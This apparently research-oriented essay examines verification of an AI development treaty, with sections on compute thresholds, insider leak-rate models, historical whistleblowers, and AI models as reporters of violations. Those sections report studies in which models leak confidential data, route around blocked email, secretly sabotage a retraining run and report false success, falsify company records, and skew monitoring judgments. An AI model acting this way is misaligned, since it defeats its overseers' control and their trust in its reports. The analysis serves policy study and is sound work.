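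Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Independent analysts thus misjudged the quantity that most proposed treaties would limit, even for one of the world's most closely watched companies, and insiders could have corrected them. The lower numbers also matter for whistleblower rights, because an efficient new company could build a leading model without reaching SB 53's threshold. McCandlish said Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

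This mostly makes witnesses to large hardware less useful. At the speed assumed for the technician's racks, 10,000 H100s perform 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days. A site that size is about the smallest that satellites reliably find, and with Anthropic's algorithms it could have trained any of those Claude models in under four months.

The amount of hardware needed to match an existing model also keeps falling. The usual estimate is that it falls to a third each year, but it may be falling much faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly reduction of 16 to 60 times for models from 2023 to 2025, though that range depends on one way of drawing the trend line. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in about four years on the usual estimate, and in 14 to 20 months on MIRI's. At that point, 100 H100s in a shipping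 container could train it in four months, and very few electricians or suppliers would ever come near the container.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's numbers really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. Nesov estimated that matching Anthropic's strongest models would still take at least 10²⁶ operations, even with the newest algorithms.

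Insiders who see research become more valuable if algorithms drive progress, but research can't move entirely onto small machines. According to Scher, developers find that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Davidson (2026) writes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many good ideas show little or no benefit until the training run is large. A covert team with one server would therefore discard some good ideas and keep some that fail at scale.

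*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple formula in which software progress is proportional to research labor to the power of 0.55 times computing power to the power of 0.45. The formula gives a rough estimate that a secret team with as many researchers as a leading lab but a hundredth of its computing power would progress about an eighth as fast. Nobody has tested the formula on a covert project. Progress at an eighth of a leading lab's pace would still be a serious violation.

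The team needs larger machines to go faster, and if most of the world's chips are monitored, it may be tempted to use monitored ones. Scher suggests reviewing the code of monitored training runs for undeclared methods. A data center engineer who noticed an unfamiliar algorithm could also report it, and inspectors could then ask who invented it and on what computers.

Insiders who see the hardware should stay useful longest against a state that wants to surpass the best existing models, since that still takes large experiments and a large final training run. A state that only wants to match last year's best model with published methods needs less hardware every year. It also needs no forbidden research, so its researchers may have nothing to report either.

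## How many people would have to know about a covert training effort?

A secret effort to train a leading model would probably employ a few hundred people, but far fewer might know that it broke a treaty. The best public evidence on team sizes is the contributor lists that developers publish with their models. Baker and colleagues counted the names for three models from 2023 and 2024. The table adds two from 2025, which show how widely the lists vary.

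| Model | Year | Core contributors | All listed contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 85 | 287 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 2023 | 712 | 1,254 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | 222 | 529 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 2025 | 18 | about 200 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google DeepMind) | 2025 | – | more than 3,000 |

The companies don't count contributors in the same way. Google may give credit more generously than OpenAI. DeepSeek built R1 on its earlier model V3, so the 18 core contributors didn't do all the work behind R1.

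The lists also leave out many possible witnesses. OpenAI's list apparently omits the Microsoft staff who ran the machines that trained GPT-4. Baker and colleagues think the lists miss data center builders and technicians, suppliers' employees, and the developers' own product staff. But some of the people listed probably did one small task and never saw the rest of the project.

All these teams worked openly, and their employers had no reason to keep them small. A Prover hiding a training run would use as few people as it could. The French company Mistral, which trains its own language models, gives some idea of how few that might be. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) estimates that about 27 of Mistral's 440 staff are machine learning researchers, with a likely range of 12 to 57. This estimate is rough, since the individual counting methods behind it gave between 32 and 100. It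 also excludes the engineers a large training run needs.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. If a covert project hired 300 of them, or 6%, their former colleagues would notice that they had left.

### Builders, technicians and suppliers

Scher and colleagues estimate that AI hardware makers employ about a million people. Very few of them could learn of a particular hidden site. The useful witnesses are those who handled the site's hardware order or worked in the building, and their number depends on how the Prover arranges its chips.

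*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that a secret run of 10²⁷ operations, completed at one site within two years, would need about 20,000 H100s, 32 megawatts of power and at least 5,000 square meters of space. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use that much electricity, so a Prover there would have few places to hide such a site. The site would need technicians for as long as it ran. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that the biggest obstacle to putting such a site under the sea is the hands-on maintenance that large training runs require.

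The Prover could instead spread the run over many small groups of chips that exchange updates over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that this would take tens of thousands of groups, with technicians visiting each one. MIRI rightly says that the Prover couldn't guarantee that none of the technicians would report the network, but this may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Each group could stay within the 16 chips that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, so a technician who services a few of them would see nothing illegal unless someone mentioned the network.

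Building owners may be better witnesses. Sixteen H100s and their cooling use about as much electricity as 20 American homes, day and night, and Parshall shows that a utility could easily spot them if they had their own meter. To hide them, the Prover would need a willing business that already uses at least five times as much electricity. Hiding 20,000 chips in groups of 16 would require 1,250 hosts, not counting the extra computation that a scattered run requires. Each host would know it was hiding somebody's computers, though it might believe the computers were mining cryptocurrency.

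Thousands of people can keep small illegal sites running at once. By Parshall's estimate, about 4,000 cannabis farms in British Columbia were stealing electricity at the peak in the early 2010s, each using roughly as much power as 16 H100s. The utility cut the theft by over 80%, mainly by comparing the power it sent down each line with the power its customers paid for. But the growers weren't one organization, so a tip about one farm didn't expose the others. A training network has to stay connected, so inspectors who find one group of chips may be able to trace the rest.

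### Working on the project and knowing that it breaks a treaty

Suppose 300 people work on a forbidden training run. The staff who label data may think they are improving a product. The engineers who launch the run know how many chips it uses and for how long, so they can work out that it exceeds the treaty's limit. But a manager can tell them that the inspectorate has approved the run, and they can't check because the company's declaration to the inspectorate is confidential. Perhaps only 20 people would then know for certain that it was a violation: the executives and officials who ordered it, whoever wrote the false declaration, and the specialists who fool the monitoring equipment.

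If the inspectorate showed employees the parts of the declaration that cover their own work, as Baker and colleagues propose, the number of potential whistleblowers could rise from 20 to 300. This is probably the easiest way to increase that number.

Recruitment also adds to the number of people who know, even when they refuse. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, counting graduate students. Another estimated that Europe has 200 or more. A Prover that needed five such researchers and had none in its own intelligence services might have to approach ten, and the five who refused would still know that someone had asked.

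### The chance that at least one person reports

A simple model shows how the number of people matters. Let p be the leak rate, the chance that one person who knows of the violation reveals it in a given year. That person stays silent for the year with probability 1 − p. If N people each decide independently over T years, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N × T times. The chance of at least one report is therefore:

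**1 − (1 − p)^(N × T)**

A reasonable value for T is two years. Parshall calculates that under strict limits like MIRI's, a run longer than about 740 days wouldn't be worth starting, because a later run with better chips and algorithms would overtake it. Two years probably understates how long people have to leak, since some learn of the project during planning and construction, and they can still talk after the run ends. The table shows the results for four group sizes.

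| People who know | p = 0.01% a year | p = 0.1% a year | p = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4% | 4% | 33% |
| 300 | 6% | 45% | over 99% |
| 1,250 | 22% | 92% | over 99% |
| 5,000 | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |

If 300 people know about the effort, a leak could be anywhere from very unlikely to almost certain, depending on p, the chance that each person talks. Having ten times as many people has about the same effect as making each person ten times more likely to talk. An analyst could probably estimate the number of people to within a factor of ten by studying how a lab is organized, but an estimate of p could be off by a factor of a hundred or more because nobody has measured it for AI.

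As a very rough comparison, the 2024 open letter had 13 signatories, equal to about 0.3% of the 5,000 technical staff that Scher and colleagues estimate. But they were only criticizing company policies, some of them anonymously. Exposing a state's secret project would be far more dangerous, so presumably a smaller share of staff would do it.

### Grimes's estimate from exposed conspiracies

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to measure the leak rate in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). Grimes wanted to know whether alleged conspiracies such as a faked moon landing could have lasted as long as believers say. The study uses a model much like the one above and takes p from three real cases:

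- **PRISM**, the US National Security Agency (NSA) program that collected internet communications and that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Grimes assumed 30,000 insiders and six years.
- **The Tuskegee study**, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Grimes assumed 6,700 insiders and 25 years.
- **Flawed forensic work at the FBI**, which one of its own scientists exposed in the 1990s. Grimes assumed 500 insiders and six years.

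For each case, Grimes in effect chose the value of p that gives the secret a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. The values were about 0.0004% a year for PRISM and Tuskegee, and about 0.025% for the FBI. At the lower rate, a secret shared by about 2,500 people has a 5% chance of coming out within five years. A faked moon landing, which Grimes thought would have involved 411,000 people, would have come out within four years.

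The study implies that a project of 300 people lasting two years would probably stay secret, although it became popular as proof that big secrets can't last. The chance of a leak is about 0.2% at the study's lower rate and 14% at its higher one.

Critics point out that Grimes picked cases that had already leaked. The sample leaves out secrets that never came out and those that lasted unusually long, such as the Soviet biological weapons program, whose large workforce stayed silent for years. Including them would lower p, but correcting the insider counts would raise it. The figure of 30,000 for PRISM is roughly the NSA's entire staff, most of whom presumably knew nothing about the program. If only 1,000 knew, p would be about 30 times higher for that case. It's hard to say which error is larger.

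The three cases are also a poor guide to whistleblowing under a treaty. All of them happened in the United States, where the press is free and people who expose the government are rarely killed for it. None of the insiders could go to an international body that had promised to protect them. A whistleblower program is supposed to raise p, so past rates can't show how high p would go.

### Why screening for loyalty breaks the model

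The formula assumes that each person decides independently whether to leak. A government running a secret project would try hard to prevent that. It would choose people with similar loyalties, house them together, watch them, and remove anyone who seemed unhappy. These measures lower the average leak rate and also tend to make team members alike, so either nearly all of them are loyal or the screening has failed in a way that affects many of them.

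Suppose 300 people know of a violation for two years, and each has an average 0.1% chance of reporting it per year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 45%. Now suppose the same average comes from two kinds of project. In nine projects out of ten, the screening works and nobody ever talks. In the tenth, it fails and each person has a 1% chance of talking each year. The tenth project will almost certainly leak, so the chance of a report from a project picked at random is only 10%. Adding more people can't raise it above 10%, because nobody in the other nine projects would talk, however large they were.

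The real world is less extreme than this, but any table that assumes people decide independently will overstate the chance that someone on a large, carefully chosen team reports the project. It may also miss sudden failures of secrecy. A fatal accident or a purge of the leadership could turn a loyal team against the project, and several people might then come forward in the same month.

Screening works less well on people the Prover didn't choose, such as suppliers' staff and the hosts of hidden chips. Their decisions about whether to report are closer to independent, so if they understand what they have seen, a hundred of them may be more useful to an inspectorate than a hundred vetted researchers.

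### The Manhattan Project

People often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as proof that a state can keep a huge effort secret. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that the project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, all of whom had FBI background checks. According to an official history quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US*, counterintelligence agents posed as electricians, painters and gamblers, and one worked as a hotel clerk for over two years. The public learned about the bomb only when the United States used it in August 1945.

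Soviet intelligence knew about the Manhattan Project years before the American public did. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass all passed it information from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Fuchs had come with a British delegation, and the Americans relied on Britain's vetting and didn't identify him as a spy until 1949. A covert training effort that violated a treaty would have to stay secret from the rival government, not just from the public.

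Like PRISM, the case doesn't settle the leak rate, because it's unclear how many people knew the secret. Most of the 129,000 were construction and factory workers who didn't know what they were making. Dividing three spies by the whole workforce over two years gives a rate of about 0.001% a year. If about 3,000 people understood the purpose, which is only a guess, the rate is 0.05%. For 300 people over two years, the chance of a leak is 0.6% at the first rate and 26% at the second. Both rates are too low if there were other spies.

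The three also differ from the whistleblowers a treaty would rely on. They gave technical secrets to a country they admired to help it build the same weapon. An AI engineer who reports a violation would be trying to stop a project and wouldn't need to reveal how it works. Some people might find that easier to justify.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. AI companies already keep much of their research private, so a halt in publication would reveal less today. But if several hundred well-known researchers disappeared from their jobs, outsiders might still learn a lot from their absence.

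### Recent estimates for AI

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, reports the group's estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the rest would need more than a decade before its AI could improve itself fast enough to give a decisive advantage.

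Of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI counted, that 1.5% would still be about 300,000, and with cooling they would draw nearly 500 megawatts. To stay below the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably detect a site, the Prover would have to divide them among about 50 sites, each with its own builders, guards and technicians. The long time the project needs to succeed would also give its staff many more chances to talk. Over a decade, even if only 300 people knew the truth, the chance that at least one would report it would be 26% at a leak rate of 0.01% and 95% at 0.1%.

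A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes what appears to be the plan's overall estimate, a less than 10% chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and progress fast enough to win. The chance of staying hidden could be much higher than that. For example, a project with a 45% chance of staying hidden and a 20% chance of progressing fast enough would have a 9% chance of doing both. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

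MIRI is more confident about scattered projects, calling it "highly unlikely" that one could stay secret. It gives no number, and its judgment also relies on chip tracking and inspections. Neither group has published a separate estimate of how often insiders would come forward, so their conclusions can't be used to work out p.

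## What happens when AI does most of the research?

AI could greatly reduce the number of people a covert project needs, and so the number of possible witnesses. Suppose agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, did so much of the work that 30 people could run a project that now takes 300. Over two years, the chance that at least one of the 30 would report it is about 6% if each has a 0.1% chance of doing so per year, and 45% if each has a 1% chance. With 300 people, those figures are 45% and over 99%.

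The leak rate itself would probably fall too. A government that needs 300 specialists has to accept some it knows little about, but one that needs 30 could choose people it has trusted for years. Outsiders would also be less likely to notice 30 people leaving the top AI companies, because that is about 0.6% of their technical staff and could look like ordinary turnover.

The real loss of witnesses may be less than tenfold, though. The 20 or so people who would know for certain that the work broke a treaty are mostly executives and officials, whom AI is unlikely to replace. Automation mainly removes the other 280, who could have recognized the violation if inspectors had shown them the declaration.

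### How far automation has gone

AI already does much of the engineering in AI development. Clark (2026) writes in *Automating AI Research* that developers increasingly use AI to test and check code as well as write it, and concludes that AI can now automate a major component of AI research and development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand almost all their coding to AI.

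METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Clark reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR later found Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests can measure.

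Original research has been harder to automate. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are too few to settle how well agents handle open-ended questions. In many other tests over the past year, agents made progress on AI research, but mostly on narrow tasks where success is easy to check.

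The developers' own assessments also suggest that people still have a role in AI research. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the model "well below" the company's human researchers and engineers. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering at a leading lab by a factor of about 1.6 but overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2, because progress also depends on research ideas and computing power.

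A covert project could therefore reduce its engineering staff sooner than its research staff, and that may be enough to bring the total down to about 30 people. Mistral has only about 27 machine learning researchers, not counting the engineers a large training run needs, and AI agents are best at replacing those engineers.

An inspectorate would have to keep revising its estimate of how many people a project needs. As a starting point, it could use Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which divides a frontier lab's work into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Tasks with low ratings show which specialists a Prover would still have to recruit.

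### Who would still be needed

Even if AI could do all the engineering, Baker and colleagues expect that people would still lead organizations, build and maintain data centers, and oversee AI systems. Suppliers and guards would remain as well.

Leaders would still know who ordered the project, who paid for it and what the declaration left out, but they have the most to lose from a report. The people who oversee the agents may be better witnesses. Someone who assigns work to hundreds of agents and reads their summaries could see data preparation, training and testing, which a project staffed by people would divide among several teams. The Prover could show each overseer only part of the work, but it would then need more overseers.

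Automating research does little to reduce the physical workforce. Electricians, technicians and suppliers would still see the power, racks and chips they see now. Guards might notice that a heavily protected building with an enormous power supply has only a dozen regular visitors. But a state would probably pick its guards from its own security services, so the builders and suppliers are more promising as whistleblowers.

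Scher points out that most AI research now needs both experts and computing power, but will need only computing power once AI can do the research. A secret data center could then run both the experiments and the agents that design them. Inspectors who now concentrate on reaching researchers should put more effort into reaching people who handle hardware.

That won't help much with a ban on research. Much forbidden research would need so little hardware that the researchers are almost its only witnesses. If AI agents replace them, one person with a server might be able to do some of it alone. Automation would therefore weaken insider reporting most for small-scale research, where a treaty relies on it most. Ideas that work only at large scale would still require bigger machines.

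MIRI's draft treaty is meant to avoid this situation by stopping AI development before AI can automate AI research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. One further rule Scher suggests would limit code to 5% of a model's training data, which might keep research dependent on people for longer. Developers would resist this rule, since programming is one of the most valuable uses of AI, and it wouldn't affect capable models that already exist.

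### Could the models report violations themselves?

Baker and colleagues briefly suggest a replacement for the missing human witnesses. A treaty could require developers to train every model that does engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. An agent asked to start an undeclared training run would refuse and send a message to the inspectorate.

Some models already report wrongdoing without being trained to. In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional company's incriminating documents and an email tool, and the model reported the company. *Investigating Alignment Conflicts in Tool-Calling Enabled LLMs*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, tested openly available models in 128 scenarios from 16 fields. The models overrode their instructions in up to 47.7% of cases, but that figure includes copying data out and tampering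 with evidence as well as whistleblowing.

The same model can also react differently to the same evidence. In one scenario from *Why did my model do that*, a model has to improve a company's email to investors and finds a file showing that the company's main client uses the product to spy on a population. Sometimes the model adds a warning to the email, sometimes it refuses the task, and sometimes it simply improves the email.

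*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) provides the broadest comparison. The researchers put 13 models in a simulated AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety result, and ran the scenario 20 times with each model. Claude Opus 4.7 sent confidential information outside the company without permission in three runs, six other models did so once each, and the remaining six never did. In total, models disclosed information in nine of 260 runs, or about 3.5%. The rate might be quite different in a real company, because the researchers searched for scenarios that produced bad behavior, and some models may have recognized that they were being tested.

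A rate of 3.5% would be very high for a human witness. If agents on a forbidden project had a hundred independent chances to report it, and tried to report it at that rate, the chance of at least one attempt would be 97%. But copies of one model share its training, so they're far less independent than a hundred people. The Prover also controls the network, so it could block the first message and then change every copy at once. It couldn't change the loyalties of 300 employees that quickly.

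A model that can't contact anyone outside the lab may still create a human witness. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Claude Opus 4.5 found that the company's model had failed a safety test it was supposed to have passed. Managers told Claude to drop the matter, and the system blocked its email to outside auditors. Claude then showed the evidence to Jenny, a fictional junior researcher, and helped her write an innocent-sounding question for a channel that other labs could read. In a covert project, an agent might tell an engineer that a run exceeds the treaty's limit when the engineer's manager had deliberately not mentioned it. The agent could also alert the engineer just by refusing the work and giving its reason.

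### False alarms

Most of these scenarios contained real wrongdoing, so they reveal little about how often a model would accuse an innocent company. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay that argues for giving models in AI companies their own reporting channels, says the models could produce an enormous number of false reports. In its example, an agent notices that someone has deleted three safety tests. This looks like sabotage, but two senior engineers approved the change and better tests have replaced the old ones. Under a treaty, an agent might similarly report a large training run because nobody told it that the inspectorate had approved the run.

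When agents do so much work, even a small error rate can produce many false reports. If a lab's agents completed a million tasks a month and wrongly reported one in 10,000, the inspectorate would receive 100 false reports a month from that lab alone. The inspectorate could ask agents to check the approved register before reporting, and treat their reports as a reason to look at records rather than as grounds for a challenge inspection.

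Developers currently discourage their models from whistleblowing. According to Lynch and colleagues, OpenAI forbids its models to act as enforcers of law or morality and names whistleblowing as an example, while Anthropic tells Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action alone. *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out*, by Dubach, quotes Anthropic's warning that whistleblowing by its models could misfire if they have incomplete or misleading information. These rules are sensible for models in everyday use, but a treaty could make a narrow exception that lets models report a few listed violations to one official recipient. Such an exception would be easier to test than a general duty to report wrongdoing.

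### Whoever runs a model can retrain it

A Prover that didn't want its AI agents to report violations could train that behavior out of them or never train it in. It might not even need to retrain them. During training, Anthropic produces "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, and uses them in safety tests. If a treaty required models to report violations, a company would probably have a version that didn't, for the same reason.

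Baker and colleagues reply that somebody has to remove the AI's reporting behavior or decide to leave it out, and that person could report it. But this adds only a few witnesses, and they may suspect nothing, because helpful-only versions have legitimate uses. The reply would be stronger if the treaty required companies to register every version that can't report, along with the machines it runs on. An engineer who saw an unregistered copy of such a version doing research would then have seen a violation, whatever the research was for.

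The Prover might ask an agent to do the retraining instead. Lynch and colleagues tested something similar by assigning models to a training run that would remove another model's ability to object to its treatment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. In one run it zeroed out the data that would have made the change, then reported success. But Claude Opus 4.7 interfered in only two runs and Grok 4.3 in three, so the Prover could choose a model less likely to interfere.

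Monitored sites could block unapproved models. Scher lists this as a possible check, but says it's difficult to verify which model chips are running, and that current methods for training models to refuse forbidden research aren't robust. The Prover can also run any model it likes on hidden chips. Self-reporting models would therefore be most useful against a company that breaks the rules with its ordinary agents on declared machines, and least useful against a state with a secret data center.

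### Agents' records as evidence

AI agents work from written instructions and produce code, commands and messages that a computer can save, whereas people can plan a violation in conversation and leave no record. A suspicious overseer could tell inspectors which project's records to read and for which dates, without copying any of them.

Records of what goes into and comes out of a large model are cheap to keep. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model. Companies can also review these records on a large scale. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found that, in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs checked, the model worked around safety controls or started other agents with their permission checks turned off.

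Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost, because the records may contain customers' data or state secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies could delete the records after a short period, perhaps days, if inspectors find no discrepancies. But a whistleblower might take months to decide to come forward, and by then the records would often be gone. Companies could keep the records of their own research agents much longer than those of customers, since these matter more to a treaty and contain less of other people's data.

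The agents may help someone falsify the records. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, the founder of a failed company tried to hide from its investors a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, and GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 in 17 each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

A treaty could make changes to AI agents' records detectable. Scher suggests a signed register of a company's code for inspectors to audit later, and the same method would work for agents' records. Each day the company would calculate a hash of that day's records and send it to the inspectorate. The hash would not reveal the records' contents. If an insider later named a date, inspectors would request that day's records and calculate the hash again. A different hash or a missing file would show that someone had changed or deleted records.

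The hash can't show that the records were honest or complete to begin with. A company could run its forbidden agents on a machine that keeps no records. Inspectors would then have to look for chip-hours that the records don't explain, or hear about the machine from someone who knew of it. Inspectors should also trust what agents did more than their written reasoning. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning contains, and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

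No human could read everything that thousands of agents write, so Scher proposes that AI screen code and agents' work for forbidden research and pass only suspicious cases to people. States may accept this more readily than close surveillance of employees. But the screening model may have preferences about the outcome. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Mythos Preview to judge whether another model had obeyed its instructions, after that model had refused on ethical grounds. Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer about 86% of the time when they said a truthful answer would be used to train such refusals away, and about 17% of the time when they reversed the consequence.

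A stricter definition of obedience reduced wrong answers to about 7%, but the model then gave no usable answer in about three-quarters of cases, mostly because it declined to judge. Inspectors could ask similarly narrow questions, such as whether a job appears in the register, and avoid telling the model what will happen to the company. They should also have people check a sample of the cases it clears, including any that a human insider has pointed out.

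## What happened to insiders who exposed secret state programs?

No AI treaty is in force, so nobody has exposed a breach of one. The closest evidence comes from people who revealed secret weapons programs. In the best-known cases they were right about the main facts, but they usually spoke more than ten years after the program began, and to a newspaper or a foreign government rather than to inspectors. Several went to prison. The two who fared best had a foreign government looking after them from the start.

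### Germany's secret air force

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have an air force after the First World War, but from 1925 the German army trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union. In March 1929 Walter Kreiser, an aircraft designer and journalist, described part of the buildup in *Die Weltbühne*, a Berlin weekly edited by Carl von Ossietzky. He pointed to a disguised military department at a Berlin airfield and hinted that some of its aircraft weren't always in Germany. Much of this was already in the minutes of a parliamentary budget committee, so Kreiser was only partly an insider, though he knew enough about aviation to see what the entries meant.

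The German government confirmed the story by prosecuting Kreiser and Ossietzky for treason and betraying military secrets. In November 1931 a court sentenced each to 18 months in prison. Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky served almost eight months before a Christmas amnesty freed him, but the Nazis arrested him again in 1933 and sent him to concentration camps. He won the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 and died under guard in Berlin in 1938.

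The foreign press took the trial as proof that Germany was rearming, but no inspectors investigated. The Allied commission that had policed German disarmament had left Germany in January 1927, two years before the article came out.

### Israel's nuclear weapons

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear site near Dimona for about nine years, until he was laid off in 1985. Israel had started building there in the late 1950s, and American officials had known about the reactor since 1960, but outsiders could only guess how many weapons Israel had. Vanunu had secretly taken about 60 photographs, some in an underground plant that extracted plutonium for bombs.

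Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, took photographs he had secretly made there to the *Sunday Times* in London. The paper had a nuclear physicist question him for two days and showed the photographs to a former American bomb designer. On October 5, 1986, it reported that Israel might have between 100 and 200 warheads, several times the usual estimate. Before the story ran, an Israeli agent persuaded Vanunu to fly to Rome, where Israel's foreign intelligence service kidnapped him and took him to Israel by ship. After a closed trial, a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason and espionage, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, Israel barred him from leaving the country.

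Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu didn't reveal a violation, and the IAEA had no right to inspect the plant he described. His photographs also showed models of bomb parts. Insiders using a treaty channel would be asked to leave out that kind of detail.

### How Biopreparat kept its secret

The Soviet biological weapons program is a closer parallel, because it broke a treaty the Soviet government had helped write. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975 and bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) explains that Britain proposed the treaty, but the Soviet Union and the United States negotiated the final text and removed Britain's provisions for on-site verification. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty, the Soviet leadership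 approved a massive expansion of its own program.

Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which the Soviet leadership set up in 1973 and 1974 and presented as a civilian biotechnology organization. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of its 52 sites, according to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999).

Estimates of Biopreparat's workforce range from 25,000 to 50,000 or more. The lowest is from Urban's *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (1993). Ken Alibek, who should have known as its first deputy director from 1988, gives about 32,000 in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (1998). The highest, from Davis, includes people at workshops and garages, and Davis adds about 15,000 at the Defense Ministry's own sites. Estimates for the whole Soviet biological weapons program are closer together. Alibek gives over 60,000, and Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet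 Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the main scholarly history, gives 65,000.

Most of these people had been told a cover story. Slides from the University of Maryland (2013) describe three levels of knowledge. The public was told that an institute did civilian research. People with some reason to ask were told that it worked on defenses against germ weapons, which the treaty allows. Only a few were cleared to know that the work was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff (about 0.7%) had that clearance.

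Many more must have guessed. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the program, remarked that only someone young and naive could have failed to understand what the work was for. But those who understood this didn't necessarily know that the work was illegal. Biopreparat scientists say that nobody told them about the treaty, and *Pravda* left out the treaty's articles containing the bans when it reported that the treaty had taken effect. Scientists at the military institutes did know about the treaty, but their superiors told them that the United States was breaking it too.

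Vector's figure allows a rough estimate of the leak rate. If 0.7% of 60,000 people had full clearance, about 430 people officially knew the secret. One of them defected in the 14 and a half years after the treaty took effect, a rate of about 0.016% per person per year. At that rate, a covert AI project that 300 people knew about would have a 9% chance of a leak in two years. The true rate was probably lower, because military sites must have cleared a larger share of their staff and some people without full clearance had worked out the purpose. But Soviet citizens had no free press and could rarely travel abroad, so engineers in a more open country might well leak more often.

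Even less has leaked from the military half of the program. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that none of the officers and officials who ran the program has ever spoken about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Outsiders learned what they know from people who worked for Biopreparat.

### The defectors and what followed

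Western governments already suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on tainted meat. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes a scholarly history that describes intelligence on the program in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value". In Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, Davis, who was on Britain's defense intelligence staff, recalls that by the mid-to-late 1980s he and his colleagues were sure a large secret program existed but couldn't prove it to skeptical politicians and academics.

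The proof came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who had headed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad since 1975 and had worked on an antibiotic-resistant strain of plague. In the fall of 1989 he walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum, according to Zilinskas's *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (2006). Zilinskas later dated the defection to March, but Leitenberg's date of late October fits better with the account of Davis, who took part in the debriefing that autumn. Pasechnik described a program about ten times larger than Western agencies had suspected.

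Pasechnik told Urban that he had learned the program's aims from top-secret documents but discovered only after defecting that it broke a treaty. So for 14 years, the director of a major institute could not have reported a treaty violation, because he didn't know he was committing one. A treaty that relies on insiders would have to make sure they know its terms, perhaps by requiring every lab and data center to give its staff a copy.

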